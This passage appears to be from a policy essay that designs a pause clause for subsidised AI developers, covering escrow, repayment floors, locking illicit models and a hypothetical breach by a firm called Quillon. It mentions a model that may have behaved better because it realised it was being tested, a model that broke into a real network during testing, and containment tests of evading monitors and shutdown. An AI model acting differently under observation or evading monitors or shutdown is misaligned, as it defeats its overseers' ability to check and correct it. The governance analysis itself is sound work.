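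Developers would object that five weeks is too short for a technical dispute and that an unjustified stop could do them serious harm. But the panel only has to decide whether certain work took place and whether the clause forbade it, not how dangerous the work was. If the panel clears the developer, the funder restores its support and pays for the computers that stood idle. This would not make up for a lost lead, so the auditor should need specific evidence before asking for a stop.

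### What the developer forfeits

The model clause withholds as much of the support as possible until the developer has complied. The funder provides public computing time three months at a time and puts a quarter of each grant in escrow, an account held by a third party, until the agreement ends. A developer could reasonably object that it can't buy chips with money in escrow. The funder can let the developer keep the interest, but the grant will still be worth less to the developer than one paid in full. The funder has to accept that drawback to keep something it can withhold.

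After a breach, the developer also repays the grants it has received, with interest from the day of payment. This covers even the years when it was complying, because it had the use of the money in those years on a condition it later broke.

A floor prevents officials from negotiating the repayment down to nothing. The law behind the agreement sets the floor at half the grants paid, plus interest on that half, and only the legislature can waive it. The main argument against a floor is that officials may become reluctant to find a breach if a heavy penalty must follow. Having a separate panel decide whether a breach occurred reduces this problem, and officials can still waive the other half for a small or accidental breach. Congress could remove the floor, as it removed the limit on early repayment in the bank rescue, but it would have to do so in public.

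The clause also prevents the developer from ending its duty to pause by repaying the grants early. The duty lasts for the full five years because the developer promised this in return for money it received when it needed it. The escrow account stays in place after early repayment so that the developer still has something to lose if it breaks that promise.

Finally, the developer must lock away any model it trained in breach of the clause and may not use or sell it until the evaluator permits. The subsidy programmes described here offer no precedent for this, but consumer law does. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

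The lock makes cheating less attractive because a developer that is caught also loses what it gained. In the earlier formula, obeying pays if p × F is at least G, where p is the chance that the government catches the developer and enforces the penalty, F is the total forfeit and G is the gain from the forbidden model. With a lock, the developer keeps the gain only if it escapes, so obeying pays if

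p × F ≥ (1 − p) × G

In practice the lock would be somewhat weaker, because the developer's researchers would remember what they learned and could train a similar model faster next time.

### Ending the pause

The end of a pause is harder to define than the end of a CHIPS ban, which expires on a set date. A pause that expired the same way might end before the developer had fixed anything. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers should not cross agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The model clause also uses milestones, but an outsider must be able to test them.

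Good behaviour in tests would be a poor milestone because its cause can be hard to establish. The UK institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models were better trained or had realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A panel shouldn't have to decide why a model improved when the two organisations that know most about the case can't agree.

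The milestones should therefore be tests of containment. Outside teams would try to steal the model, get it past its monitors and prevent the developer from shutting it down. The pause would end once they had failed for a set period under agreed conditions. Their failure wouldn't prove that the model is safe, since a stronger attacker might succeed. But both sides can see whether a team succeeded, so they could agree on that much more easily than on the model's goals.

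Each pause lasts at most six months, but the panel can renew it for up to three months at a time if it publishes its reasons. At each renewal, the evaluator must state exactly which milestone the developer has missed. A developer could try to wait out a pause with an end date, but an open-ended pause would scare off developers that meant to comply, and officials could use it to punish a company they disliked.

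*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) objects to pauses, arguing that developers would later resume from a worse position. The model clause reduces this danger by stopping research as well as large training runs, so fewer unused improvements build up. It also restarts development in stages, and for the first three months the developer may use no more than 15 percent of its computing for capabilities work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) gives a rough estimate that a cap at this level from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, but that estimate is for a long-term cap on the leading companies, not a three-month cap on one developer.

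A pause clause does not bind rivals that never signed it. If one of them releases a model with the same dangerous capability, the panel must reconsider the pause within 14 days. The panel does not have to end the pause, because a second careless developer may make the danger worse. But it must weigh Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer can put the developer with the weakest safeguards in the lead, and in some cases it should let the paused developer resume.

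### An imagined case

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Quillon signs the model agreement on 1 March 2027. The government pays Quillon $1.5 billion and puts another $500 million in escrow. Quillon also receives public computing time, and by mid-2028 it values the remaining time at $2 billion.

On 2 May 2028, during a security test, a Quillon model breaks into a real logistics company's network. Quillon reports this two days later, and the 30-day hold begins. On 30 May, the evaluator concludes that it cannot rule out one of the listed capabilities, attacking well-defended networks without human help, so the hold becomes a pause.

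Quillon moves most of its chips to serving customers. But on 12 June, a sister company abroad rents the equivalent of 30,000 H100s and starts reinforcement learning on one of Quillon's older models. The run lasts 40 days and uses about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the 10²⁶ limit that a simpler clause might have set. The chips are not in Quillon's logs, so the auditor finds nothing wrong with the fortnightly disclosures.

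On 21 July, an engineer tells the auditor about the run. The government gives notice the next day and cuts off Quillon's public computing time, and Quillon stops the run. Invoices from the rental company confirm the engineer's account. Quillon argues that the agreement does not bind its sister company and that improving an old model is different from training a new one. The panel rejects both arguments because the clause covers companies with a shared parent and expressly includes reinforcement learning. It confirms its decision on 26 August.

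At 5 percent simple interest, Quillon owes about $1.61 billion. It also loses the escrow and its future computing time, which brings the total to about $4.1 billion. If Quillon had expected a 40 percent chance of this outcome, the threat would have deterred it only if the secret model was worth less than about $2.7 billion. Without the lock on the model, that threshold would have been $1.6 billion.

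The minister responsible worries about job losses and wants to forgive the repayment. The law lets her reduce it to about $806 million, and she does. In January 2029, after the pause has been renewed once, Quillon's safeguards pass the outside test, and the company restarts capabilities work on 15 percent of its computers. The model from the secret run stays locked until the evaluator tests it.
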